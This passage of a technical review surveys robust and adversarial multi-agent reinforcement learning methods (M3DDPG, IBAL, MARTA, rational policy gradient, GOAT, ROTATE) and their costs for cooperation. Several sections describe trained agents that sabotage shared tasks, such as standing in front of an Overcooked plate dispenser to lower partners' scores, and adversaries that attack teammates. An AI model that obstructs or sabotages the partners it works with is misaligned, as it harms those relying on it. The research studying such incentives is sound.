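The gap of 0.09 between M3DDPG and MADDPG in physical deception is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is M3DDPG's step size, α, because performance is very sensitive to it and a value that works in one game may not work in another. When they trained disruptive predators against a frozen prey, M3DDPG and MADDPG prey did about equally well. The original test froze the predators instead, so this is not a direct repeat, but it suggests that M3DDPG's protection against a determined opponent is less dependable than the first results implied.

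### Results in fully cooperative games

*Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) observes that M3DDPG's improvements are limited to adversarial tasks. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, Wang and Wu (2019) tested it on a purely cooperative task, cooperative navigation, in which a team has to cover a set of landmarks. The agents share a reward based on how close the nearest agent is to each landmark, and lose points when they collide.

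Wang and Wu's method trains several policies for each agent and picks one during play. They compared it with MADDPG and M3DDPG over 10,000 test episodes, and M3DDPG scored lowest. They had expected this and attribute it to M3DDPG's unrealistic assumption that all the other agents are adversaries.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the two older methods differed in another way. Each episode had one of three wind conditions: no wind, a southeast wind or a northwest wind. The agents did not know which they would get. Wang and Wu trained MADDPG for the average over the three conditions. They trained M3DDPG for the worst condition as well as for the worst behaviour by the other agents:

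$$\max_{\theta_i}\; \min_{c\in C,\; a_j,\; j\neq i}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R_i]$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters of the agent's policy, $R_i$ its return, and $C$ the set of wind conditions. The test then drew conditions at random and averaged the scores, which is much closer to what MADDPG had trained for. A team trained for the worst wind could have lost points on this test even if it had not assumed its members were hostile. Separating the effects of the two kinds of pessimism would require one version that was pessimistic only about the wind and another that was pessimistic only about the partners.

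The step size α is another uncertainty, because the original M3DDPG paper did not include cooperative navigation among its four games and so offered no α tuned for it. Wang and Wu's account of the competitive games doesn't fit their explanation very well either. They suggest that pessimism helps more in predator-prey because it is more competitive than keep-away, but they report that their method did better against M3DDPG than against MADDPG in predator-prey, and the reverse in keep-away.

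M3DDPG did almost as well as MADDPG in a later comparison without the wind. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies errors in what agents observe, but it also reports scores without any errors, averaged over 2,000 episodes and ten runs. In cooperative navigation with three agents, MADDPG scored −388.59 and M3DDPG scored −390.94. The difference of 2.35 is negligible beside the spread of about 60 points around each score.

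Their other cooperative game is in some ways a better test of pessimism about partners. Each of two agents must reach a target landmark that only the other knows, so they have to communicate. Each earns more when the other gets close to its target. An agent that had learned to distrust its partner's messages should do badly here. M3DDPG scored slightly higher than MADDPG (−39.55 against −45.79), but the gap was again much smaller than the spread of more than 20 points. Small perturbations would leave most of a message intact, which may be why M3DDPG showed no sign of distrust.

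Han and colleagues also trained and tested both methods with errors in the observations. M3DDPG scored slightly higher in both cooperative games, whether the errors were random or chosen by a trained adversary. In navigation with the trained adversary, for example, it scored −515.85 and MADDPG scored −537.56, with spreads of more than 70. Across all these comparisons, cooperative teams scored about the same with either method.

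Researchers still use M3DDPG as a baseline. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) attacked trained teams by altering both the agents' observations and their actions. In a game with three cooperating predators and one prey, the M3DDPG team earned 136.30 without an attack, and the MADDPG team earned 134.59. Guo and colleagues kept only the robust models whose reward without an attack was comparable to or higher than that of the ordinary models, so these scores can't show whether robust training usually lowers that reward. They also altered the algorithm to suit a critic shared by the whole team, so that each update perturbed every agent's action.

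Under attack, the M3DDPG team lost a larger share of its reward than the MADDPG team did:

| Agents attacked | MADDPG's loss | M3DDPG's loss | MADDPG's reward | M3DDPG's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64% | 3.85% | 131.04 | 131.06 |
| 2 | 4.52% | 6.27% | 128.50 | 127.76 |
| 3 | 5.44% | 6.55% | 127.26 | 127.37 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that better-trained models give an attacker more accurate gradients to exploit. A simpler explanation for most of M3DDPG's larger percentage losses is that it started with a slightly higher reward and both teams ended with almost the same one. That 1.71-point starting advantage could easily be due to chance, since rewards varied by about 70 points from one episode to the next and each average covered 2,500 episodes. In this version, at least, M3DDPG did not visibly protect the team when its members' actions went wrong.

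### What the agents did to each other

All the cooperative results above are scores for teams that trained together. Even if pessimism about partners caused the low score Wang and Wu reported, it would show only worse performance, and Wang and Wu measured nothing that could show hostility. The M3DDPG agents might have crowded the same landmark or stayed so far apart that they left some landmarks uncovered.

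Counting collisions would have helped to tell these apart. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* had already reported that, in cooperative navigation, pairs of MADDPG agents collided about half as often per episode as pairs trained with a single-agent method. More collisions under M3DDPG would have suggested poor coordination, and fewer collisions with more uncovered landmarks would have suggested withdrawal.

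Neither pattern would establish preemptive hostility. Agents in cooperative navigation cannot disable one another, and because they share rewards, an agent that rams a teammate also lowers its own. Keep-away is more promising because its agents learn to push an opponent off the landmark. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, that opponent was trying either to reach the landmark itself or only to disrupt the team. They never replaced it with a harmless, unfamiliar agent.

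## What robust training costs when every teammate works properly

Wang and Wu reported a low score for M3DDPG, which suggested that worst-case training might reduce a team's performance even when nothing goes wrong. Three methods from 2026 provide more detail on this possible loss. They differ mainly in which part of the system the worst case affects. One isolates teammates from each other, another makes a single agent malfunction at a bad moment, and the third disturbs the environment rather than the agents.

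All three extend learners such as QMIX, which the studies also use as an ordinary baseline. During training, QMIX scores each agent's action separately and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's return. Raising one agent's score never lowers that estimate, so after training each agent can pick its own highest-scoring action without consulting the others.

### An adversary that isolates teammates

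*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBAL, which trains agents against an adversary that tries to stop teammates from influencing one another. IBAL randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each training episode. It then blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those that have the least statistical connection to what the larger group is doing. Once the team succeeds at least 80% of the time, IBAL gradually makes these replacements more likely.

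In the kitchen, the cook would lose sight of the helper, and the helper would sometimes wander away from the counter. Lee and colleagues tested the method mainly in StarCraft battles, where each agent controls one unit and the team fights a scripted army. The overrides in these battles tend to be retreats, such as a marine backing away from the front line or a medical aircraft leaving the wounded behind.

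The table gives win rates in per cent. "Attacked" means the interaction-breaking adversary was active, and "one disabled" means one randomly chosen unit stood still for the whole battle.

| Battle | QMIX, clean | IBAL, clean | QMIX, attacked | IBAL, attacked | QMIX, one disabled | IBAL, one disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 96.0 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99.2 | 99.5 | 6.2 | 91.7 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
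| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | 97.6 | 99.5 | 3.1 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| 8 marines a side | 92.8 | 99.3 | 7.3 | 88.4 | 13.3 | 87.0 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | 98.8 | 99.0 | 18.8 | 91.3 | 80.8 | 99.0 |
| 1 medical aircraft, 2 marauders and 7 marines a side | 98.6 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 51.0 | 92.7 |

On average, the robust teams won 99.3% of undisturbed battles and the ordinary teams won 97.2%. Under attack, the robust teams averaged 86.2% and the ordinary teams 5.9%. Lee and colleagues also tested a food-gathering game, a less predictable version of the StarCraft battles, and a different base learner. Including these tests, the robust team scored higher without an attack in 13 of 15 comparisons, and lower by 1.0 and 0.2 points in the other two.

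One likely reason for the good clean scores is that IBAL doesn't attack in every training episode. The program draws the size of the smaller group at random, from zero up to a permitted maximum, and zero means no attack. Half of all episodes are therefore clean on maps where the maximum is one agent, and one in five where it is four. The agents also start from a policy already trained normally for a million steps. They stay practised in normal cooperation, unlike Villin and colleagues' maximin policy in the prisoner's dilemma.

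When win rates are close to 100%, it is hard to see whether robust training helps or hurts. Differences are easier to see in the less predictable battles, which vary the units and their starting positions. With the three available armies, QMIX won 60.9%, 45.3% and 54.7% of undisturbed battles, and IBAL won 78.1%, 51.6% and 77.2%. The difference for the second army is well within the variation between runs. With the first army, QMIX trained with occasional random actions won 71.9%, so much of the improvement there seems to come from more varied experience rather than from training against a worst case.

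Some robust methods did perform worse when every teammate worked properly. In the food-gathering game with five agents, ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary that distorts observations, succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 80% for QMIX. With ten agents, all five robust methods, including IBAL, scored one to five points below QMIX's 97%. These losses were small, and they disappeared with fifteen agents.

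### Malfunctions at chosen moments

An adversary that interferes constantly can teach agents to be too cautious. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalizing interference. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners during training. The Switcher observes the game and decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one. The Adversary then makes that agent act either randomly or in the most damaging way it can find, while the other agents carry on.

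The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty *c* for every malfunction it causes. Suppose that freezing the kitchen helper lowers the team's reward by 1 point while the helper is wiping the counter and by 6 points while it is carrying the only pot of soup. If *c* is 2, the Switcher loses 1 point by freezing the helper at the counter and gains 4 by freezing it with the soup, so it waits until the helper is carrying the soup. In a traffic game, where agents must cross junctions without colliding, the Switcher learned to intervene mainly at intersections, entrances and exits.

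Lowering the cost *c* makes malfunctions more frequent, and as *c* approaches zero, the Switcher can gain from causing them everywhere. A variant replaces this cost with a fixed budget of malfunctions. In both versions, at most one agent malfunctions at a time during training, so each agent has plenty of working teammates to learn from.

Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with the same learners trained without it. The final returns with QMIX, with the standard deviation across three training runs, were:

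| Task | QMIX, with malfunctions | MARTA, with malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
| Food gathering | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Group pursuit of an evader | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines a side | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines a side | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 |

The table has no column for fault-free performance because these evaluations all ran with malfunctions switched on, and the published table of final returns gives no fault-free score for comparison. The improvements are evidence that MARTA tolerates faults, but they can't show how much it lowers returns, if at all, when every teammate works properly.

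In another traffic game experiment, Mguni and colleagues varied how often malfunctions happened. They report that QMIX's return dropped quickly as malfunctions became more frequent, while MARTA's did not. If MARTA's return hardly depends on the malfunction rate, its fault-free return is probably close to the one in the table. QMIX's fault-free return could be lower or higher than MARTA's. A team that does equally well with and without faults may have become very good at handling them, or it may not be taking advantage of their absence.

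Mguni and colleagues also compared their method, MARTA, with M3DDPG in the pursuit game, again with malfunctions turned on, and MARTA did better. The test consisted of sudden, complete failures, so it is unsurprising that training with such failures prepared agents better than training with M3DDPG's small imagined deviations.

### A worst case outside the team

In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), the adversary controls how the environment responds to the team's actions, within a budget ρ. Every teammate follows its own policy throughout, so the agents are not trained against adversarial teammates.

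The main difficulty is getting all the agents to prepare for the same worst case. Suppose two agents control the heating and cooling of different parts of a building. If each prepared for the weather that would be worst for itself, one might plan for a heatwave and the other for a cold spell, and their choices could work against each other. Qu and colleagues prove that this mismatch can happen, and they avoid it by having every agent prepare for the case that is worst for the team as a whole. Each agent can then still choose its action alone, as in QMIX.

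One version of the method supposes that at every step, with probability ρ, the environment may jump to any outcome at all. If the worst outcome is a state in which the team earns nothing more, the training target becomes:

$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{next}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated return from the next step on, averaged over the environment's normal behaviour. The only change from ordinary training is the factor (1 − ρ), which effectively lowers the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.891, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 32% of its value instead of 90%. This kind of worst-case training makes a team short-sighted but no more suspicious. In the pantry game, short-sightedness even reduced the incentive to strike first.

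The second version lets the adversary move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from some outcomes to others. Qu and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated building. They trained the agents in one set of conditions, then changed the season, or both the season and the climate. The table shows normalised returns for the second version. VDN and QTRAN are alternatives to QMIX that combine the agents' scores differently. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments and focuses on the worst rewards among them.

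| Base learner | Season changed: ordinary | Season changed: robust | Season changed: GroupDR | Both changed: ordinary | Both changed: robust | Both changed: GroupDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| QMIX | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.499 | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.383 |
| QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.861 | 0.508 | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.520 |

Qu and colleagues report that under the original training conditions, the clean case here, robust training did not necessarily reduce the return and in several cases raised it. They contrast this with single-agent learning, where caution often lowers the return, and suggest that robustness helps a team cope with errors that arise because each agent sees only part of the situation and acts alone. That explanation would also fit IBAL's clean scores, although neither study isolates the cause.

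### How much pessimism is too much

With VDN, GroupDR scored 0.624 after the change of season, far below ordinary training's 0.877. When the climate changed as well, GroupDR still scored 0.624, while ordinary training fell to 0.440. Like the guarding cook, GroupDR did worse in the easier condition and better in the harder one. Qu and colleagues adapted the method to QMIX and QTRAN themselves, and those versions scored below ordinary training in both conditions.

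The newer methods also perform worse when researchers raise the budget too far. Qu and colleagues tested theirs in a StarCraft battle with noise added to the enemies' apparent positions. As they raised the budget, ρ, the win rate first rose and then fell, which they attribute to excessive caution. Lee and colleagues found that letting the adversary take over too many agents, or hide too much from them, made it harder to learn a robust policy. They measured this with one unit disabled, so the team did poorly even on the kind of test it was training for.

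In a related study of cyber defence, *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024), Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis varied what a learning defender assumes about an attacker's knowledge. They found that preparing for the worst case, instead of the most probable one, could leave the defender with a worse policy. This result concerns overestimating an opponent, and the study did not test what happens when the other agent is trying to help.

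### Robustness that does not carry over

A team's score under attack depends heavily on which attack the researchers choose. Lee and colleagues included WALL, a robust method that trains against an attack called Wolfpack. Wolfpack overrides one agent's actions and then attacks teammates, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response. Across the six battles in the StarCraft table above, WALL won between 83.3% and 98.8% of the time under Wolfpack, but only between 0% and 26.2% under the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL transferred better between the two attacks, winning between 70.1% and 98.9% of the time under Wolfpack, though WALL still had the higher win rate there in four of the six battles.

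Li, Mao and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale in 2025, running more than 80,000 experiments in four environments. They covered 13 kinds of disturbance and 15 hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rates, that researchers choose before training. Tuning a team to perform well without disturbances also made it more robust to mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew stronger.

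They also found that robustness did not reliably carry over from one kind of disturbance to another, or from disturbances that affect the whole team to those that affect one member. A policy that tolerated noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. An unfamiliar but helpful partner differs from a disabled or attacked teammate at least as much as those disturbances differ from each other, so a high score under attack is weak evidence that a policy will cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

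In the study, adjusting hyperparameters alone substantially improved cooperation, robustness and recovery after disruptions, including for robust methods. Lee and colleagues tuned IBAL's additional settings for particular tasks but left the settings it shares with QMIX at their defaults. Some of IBAL's small lead in undisturbed battles may therefore come from tuning.

### Whether robust agents make less use of good teammates

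Robust training can change how teammates work together without lowering their score when every teammate works properly. With eight marines a side, disabling one marine cut QMIX's win rate from 92.8% to 13.3%, while IBAL's fell only from 99.3% to 87.0%. Discussing their results in the less predictable battles, Lee and colleagues conclude that IBAL's policies depend less on fragile interactions between agents. The win rates don't show whether the agents rely on each other less all the time, which would be a form of withdrawal, or rely on each other as much as before and adapt when a teammate drops out.

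The clean win rate is a weak check for withdrawal when a team can win without one of its members. In the battle with a colossus, IBAL won 99.0% of the time whether or not one unit was disabled, so its agents could have wasted a teammate without lowering the win rate. The battle with three marines a side is a stricter check, because losing one marine cut IBAL's win rate from 98.6% to 25.0%. Since IBAL won nearly every undisturbed battle there, it probably wasn't leaving any marine idle. But the marines could all have been fighting hard without responding much to each other.

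The food-gathering game tests joint work more directly. Some items are too heavy for one agent, so several must stand next to them and lift at the same time. Agents that had learned to keep apart would leave these items behind. IBAL succeeded 83%, 96% and 99% of the time with teams of five, ten and fifteen, compared with 80%, 97% and 96% for QMIX. This is fairly good evidence that keeping apart was not widespread among IBAL agents.

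Lee and colleagues also describe what IBAL's agents did in a few battles. When the adversary drove the medical aircraft away, wounded soldiers followed it, got healed and returned to the fight. When one marine was disabled, the healthier marines held the front line while the weaker ones fell back, and the survivors later concentrated their fire on a single enemy. These examples suggest that the agents had not learned to do without their teammates. But every battle involved an attack or a disabled unit, and agents that seek help when they are in trouble might still keep their distance when everything is working.

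Mguni and colleagues measured behaviour more systematically. With malfunctions switched on, they recorded how often agents collided in traffic, how often pursuers caught the evader and how often StarCraft units fired on the same enemy. Some of these measurements are ambiguous. Fewer collisions, for example, could mean that the agents time their crossings better or that they hang back from the junction. It would be useful to measure how often units share a target in battles without malfunctions. If they did so less often than QMIX's units but won just as often, that would suggest they had begun to fight separately.

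The StarCraft battles could not have revealed preemptive hostility, because units have no action for attacking a teammate. Every score for these methods also comes from a team whose members trained together. The agents had millions of steps to adapt to each other's habits, including any caution the adversary taught them, and two cautious agents that expect caution from each other may work well together. A partner from outside the team would not have had the chance to adapt.

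## Adversarial training partners that sabotage the shared task

The adversaries in IBAL and MARTA interfere only part of the time. An adversary with no such limits can lower its partner's return more easily by ruining the task for both of them. In a cooking task, for example, it can simply not cook, or block the plates so that nobody can serve soup.

Lauffer and colleagues attribute this self-sabotage to training objectives that reward something other than success in the underlying game. Developers want to use only the learner, or "victim", after training. The adversary's sabotage is evidence about its own objective, not about how the learner will treat its partners.

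### Why a saboteur teaches nothing

Lauffer and colleagues' simplest example is a one-move game in which both players receive the same payoff. They label the actions only with letters. If the game were set in a kitchen, the learner could leave the plates on the left or right counter, and the adversary could look for them on the left, look on the right, or smash them.

| Learner's action | Adversary looks left | Adversary looks right | Adversary smashes the plates |
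|---|---|---|---|
| Leave plates on the left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leave plates on the right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always smashes the plates, so the learner's return is −1 whatever its probability *p* of choosing left. Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards the actions that earned more, but here both actions earn the same. More training therefore would not teach the learner that the location of the plates matters when its partner is helpful.

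Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational. Its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner, meaning no other policy would earn more with that partner. Looking left or right for the plates is a best response to a partner that leaves them on that side. Smashing the plates is never a best response, so the rule excludes it.

If the learner always chooses left, the rational adversary looks right and the payoff is 0. The learner can learn from this adversary, because choosing right more often would earn it more. If the learner chooses left with probability *p*, it earns *p* with an adversary that looks left and 1 − *p* with one that looks right. The lower of the two is highest at *p* = 0.5, so choosing each side half the time guarantees the learner 0.5 with any rational partner.

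The even mixture that provides this guarantee also earns only 0.5 with a friendly partner that always looks left, while a learner that knew this partner's habit would earn 1. In a longer game the learner could watch its partner and adapt, but with a single move it can only hedge.

In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because minimising the opponent's return is already a best response to that opponent.

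### Steering a rational adversary

The rule is hard to build directly into a training objective, so Lauffer and colleagues use a third policy, called a manipulator, which takes the learner's place while the adversary trains. The adversary is trained to maximise its return with the manipulator, so it learns only behaviour that works well with some partner. The manipulator is trained to lower the learner's return, which it can do only by changing what the adversary learns.

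Suppose the learner leaves the plates on the left and the manipulator leaves them on the right. The adversary learns to look on the right because it scores by looking there. When it then plays with the learner, it looks on the wrong side.

The method, rational policy gradient, finds such manipulations by calculus. Let φ, θ and μ be the parameters of the learner, the adversary and the manipulator. The program starts with a trial update that improves the adversary's return with the manipulator:

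$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, U(\theta,\mu)$$

It then has the updated adversary play with the learner, and moves the manipulator in the direction that lowers the learner's return:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \beta\,\nabla_\mu\, U(\varphi,\theta')$$

This second gradient exists because θ′ depends on μ, so a small change to the manipulator changes what the adversary learns. Researchers call this technique opponent shaping. Finally, the adversary makes its real update, again to increase its score when paired with the manipulator. The learner needs no manipulator because it is already trained to maximise its own return.

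The manipulator could cheat by keeping the adversary away from every situation the learner creates, so that the adversary plays badly with the learner only because those situations are unfamiliar. To prevent this, the adversary spends a small part of its training paired with the learner, where it also tries to score. If this part is too large, the manipulator loses all its influence.

In the plates game, the learner and adversary can keep switching sides in response to each other indefinitely. Lauffer and colleagues found that the learner settled on the even mixture if the program made enough trial updates before each change to the manipulator.

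### Results in the coin game

In a larger test, two agents moved around a grid collecting red and green coins. When they interacted, the game picked one coin at random from each agent's collection, and both agents earned a point if the colours matched. Lauffer and colleagues hid each agent's position from the other, so neither could react to where its partner went.

After training, they froze each learner and trained new attackers against it, some to minimise the learner's return and others to maximise its regret. The table shows the results against attackers trained under the rationality rule. PAIRED is an existing method whose adversary maximises regret during training.

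| How the learner trained | Reward at the end of training | With a return-minimising attacker | With a regret-maximising attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, rational version | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED, rational version | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training ended with a score of 0.0 because the adversary collected no coins. The learner still earned nothing with the new attackers, even though they had learned to score with some partner. An agent that has never been rewarded for a coin has no reason to collect one, so incompetence best explains the zeros. Hostility could not have shown up because the game offered no way to disable a partner.

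The rational version's 0.65 is not directly comparable with self-play's 0.98, because self-play agents finish training with a partner trained to match coins, while this learner's partner was trained to lower its reward. The comparison is fairer against the regret-maximising attacker, where the rational version scored 0.72 and self-play 0.16. The return-minimising attacker often failed to find weaknesses, so the high scores against it are weaker evidence of robustness.

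None of these attackers is an ordinary stranger. They represent unhelpful but coherent habits, chosen because the learner coped badly with them.

### The agents in front of the plate dispenser

The clearest case of one agent obstructing another comes from adversarial diversity, which rewards low cross-play scores to make policies adopt different conventions. It has no separate learner and adversary. Each policy's training score is:

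$$U(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\lambda\,\overline{U(\pi_i,\pi_j)}$$

The bar denotes the average over the other policies *j*. Lauffer and colleagues set λ to 0.25 and trained groups in "cramped room", a small Overcooked kitchen. CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, modifies adversarial diversity to discourage sabotage.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
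| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity, rational version | 240 | 240 |

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this version of the game, in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. A score of 240 therefore means twelve soups, and 1.25 means about one soup in every sixteen episodes.

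Videos of the games showed that cross-play scores were so low because agents trained with adversarial diversity or CoMeDi stood in front of the plate dispenser, so their partners could not finish a dish. The partners had done nothing hostile, but the training objective rewarded obstructing them. With λ at 0.25, a policy that scores 240 with everyone has a training score of 240 − 60 = 180, while one that cuts only its cross-play score, to 1.25, gets about 239.7. The blocking agent was not protecting itself from anything, so its behaviour is not evidence of fear or of preemptive hostility as defined here.

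Agents in the rational version could lower their cross-play scores only by learning something that was useful with some partner, and in the cramped room kitchen they did not lower them at all. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real difference in strategy, and that low cross-play scores there come from an incentive to sabotage.

A rational adversary brought the joint score down to 4.6 without deliberate obstruction when paired with a fixed self-play agent that earned 240 with a copy of itself. The fixed agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move out of the way. Either direction works if both cooks use it. An earlier draft by Lauffer and colleagues reports that the attack succeeded in two of five training runs, so such weaknesses were not easy to find. The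 scores of 1.25 from sabotage and 4.6 from clashing habits are almost the same, and only watching the agents distinguishes the two causes.

Even an agent's movements may not reveal why it makes them. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the episode whenever a partner comes too close. The robot may have learned to stop as a side effect of being rewarded for safety, or because it was rewarded for low scores with strangers. Its behavior is identical in both cases, so *ROTATE* defines sabotage as a property of the training objective.

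CoMeDi tries to remove the incentive to sabotage by making it hard for an agent to tell self-play from cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues respond with a one-move game in which the agents observe nothing. Two pairs of policies can each earn 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. They can instead earn 0.9 in self-play and −1 in cross-play by switching to actions that are worse with every possible partner. With λ at 0.25, the switch raises each policy's training score from 1 to 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. Making partners hard to identify cannot prevent this sabotage, because the agents don't need to recognise their partners to carry it out.

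Lauffer and colleagues found the same behaviour in the coin game when they added a corner square that took 0.1 points from both agents for each step either spent on it. CoMeDi agents learned to use the square in cross-play, while the rational agents avoided it. In the original coin game, where the agents could see each other, two rational agents with different conventions first collected different colours. Once they observed the mismatch, they picked up matching coins and earned a partial reward.

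### Hostile behaviour that a rational adversary can still show

The rationality rule excludes sabotage that serves no purpose in the game, but it permits aggression that benefits the aggressor. Lauffer and colleagues include a game of chicken, in which each player can give way or push ahead. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Learner's action | Adversary gives way | Adversary pushes ahead |
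|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Push ahead | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Pushing ahead is the best response to a player that gives way, so a rational adversary may do it. Under both ordinary and rational adversarial training, the adversary always pushed ahead and the learner always gave way. With a partner that also gives way, this learner gets 0 when it could have got 1 by pushing ahead. Worst-case training made the learner timid in this game because it can lose at most 1 by giving way but up to 10 by pushing ahead. In the one-round pantry game, the safest action when an attack was certain was to strike. Whether a worst-case learner should give way or strike depends more on the payoffs than on the training method.

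The rule could even allow an adversary that attacks first. Suppose each of two cooks can lock the other in the pantry. Locking up the other cook is the best response to one that always attacks, so an adversary that locks up every partner counts as rational, and a learner could train against it. Nobody has tested the method in a game with such an action.

Another gap, identified in *ROTATE*, is that an adversary can be a best response to one partner from the start of the game and still sabotage the task in any situation that this partner never reaches. It might cook perfectly with a partner that keeps to the left, but block the plates as soon as somebody walks to the right. Lauffer and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that their training method converges to rational policies. The method is also slow. In their experiments, ordinary adversarial diversity took about twice as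 long as self-play, and the rational version took about three times as long again.

### Adversaries limited to plausible partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) limits which partners the adversary can produce. Its method, GOAT, starts with a population of cooperative agents and records 100,000 games between them. A generative model learns to imitate these games. It compresses each way of playing into a list of 16 numbers and can turn a new list into a new partner, including one whose style lies between two it has seen.

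The program then freezes the model. The adversary can choose only the 16 numbers, not the partner's moves. It tries to find the numbers that give the largest gap between the partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the learner. As the learner adapts to one kind of partner, the gap shrinks and the adversary moves on to another.

This prevents sabotage only if the model has never learned to sabotage. A model trained on games between plate-blocking agents would presumably reproduce plate-blocking. The gap is also an imperfect measure of regret, because a partner's score with its own copy may not be the best score anyone could get with it. For example, a cook that only chops does badly with its own copy, so the adversary would undervalue it as a training partner, even though the learner might need to practise with it.

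A worst-case objective was still unsafe to use with the generative model. When Chaudhary and colleagues kept the model but trained the adversary to minimise the learner's return, it mostly chose one kind of partner, such as a cook standing still in a corner. That cook had not been trained to sabotage the task, but the learner could learn nothing useful from it. When paired with a held-out model that imitated human players, this learner scored lower than the one trained with GOAT. GOAT's own adversary is not rewarded for choosing that cook, because the cook also earns nothing when paired with a copy of itself.

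Chaudhary and colleagues then recruited 40 people to play in two difficult Overcooked kitchens with agents trained by six methods. The strongest earlier method was GAMMA, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which trains with partners from a similar generative model but has no adversary to select them. In a kitchen where players choose between onion and tomato soup, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best. In the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both methods were close to the best possible score there.

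The 38% lead is large, but the reported certainty is doubtful. One p-value is about 10<sup>−180</sup>, which 40 people could hardly produce unless the test treated many related observations from the same person or game as independent. The participants also rated how frustrating each agent was, which comes closer to measuring how it treated them. GOAT's ratings were similar to the other methods', so people did not find an agent trained with an adversary noticeably more obstructive.

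### Competent partners that expose weaknesses

*ROTATE* lets its adversary create partners freely but rewards it for keeping them competent. In each round of training, *ROTATE* creates a new partner that maximises the learner's regret and a best response to that partner. It then adds the partner to a store of all the earlier ones, and the learner trains with partners drawn evenly from the store.

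Even if a teammate must do well with its best-response partner from the start of the game, it can still cooperate in familiar situations and sabotage the task in unfamiliar ones. ROTATE therefore lets the teammate play with the learner for a while, then replaces the learner with the best-response partner. Part of the teammate's reward depends on how well the new pair does from that point. If the teammate blocked the plates as soon as it met the learner, the new pair would start in a blocked kitchen and the teammate would lose reward.

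Two weights set how much this competence counts, one for situations reached with the learner and one for those reached with the best response. *ROTATE* proves a lower bound on the average return that a best response can achieve with the teammate across both kinds of situation. If the weights add up to Λ, the bound is:

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}\,R^{\max}+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}\,R^{\min}$$

$R^{\max}$ is the highest average return that any teammate could achieve with its best response, and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest that any teammate could inflict on the learner. With Λ = 2, the bound lies halfway between them. Larger weights raise the bound but also make the teammates easier to work with, which does not always help the learner. In Counter Circuit, intermediate weights gave the best results with unseen partners. In a food-gathering game, results kept improving as the weights grew.

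The researchers used a five-round game to test whether the incentive to sabotage was gone. Two players earn a point by both choosing heads or both choosing tails, and either player can end the game, which makes both lose a point. The researchers checked all 341 situations in which the game could still continue. Teammates that maximised regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in more than a third of those situations. ROTATE's teammates had almost no chance of ending it in any of them.

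The main comparison used the food-gathering game and five Overcooked kitchens. The researchers paired each learner with 9 to 13 competent partners it had not trained with, including hand-written programs and trained agents. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. It also matched or beat the other methods in a further test with simulated human players.

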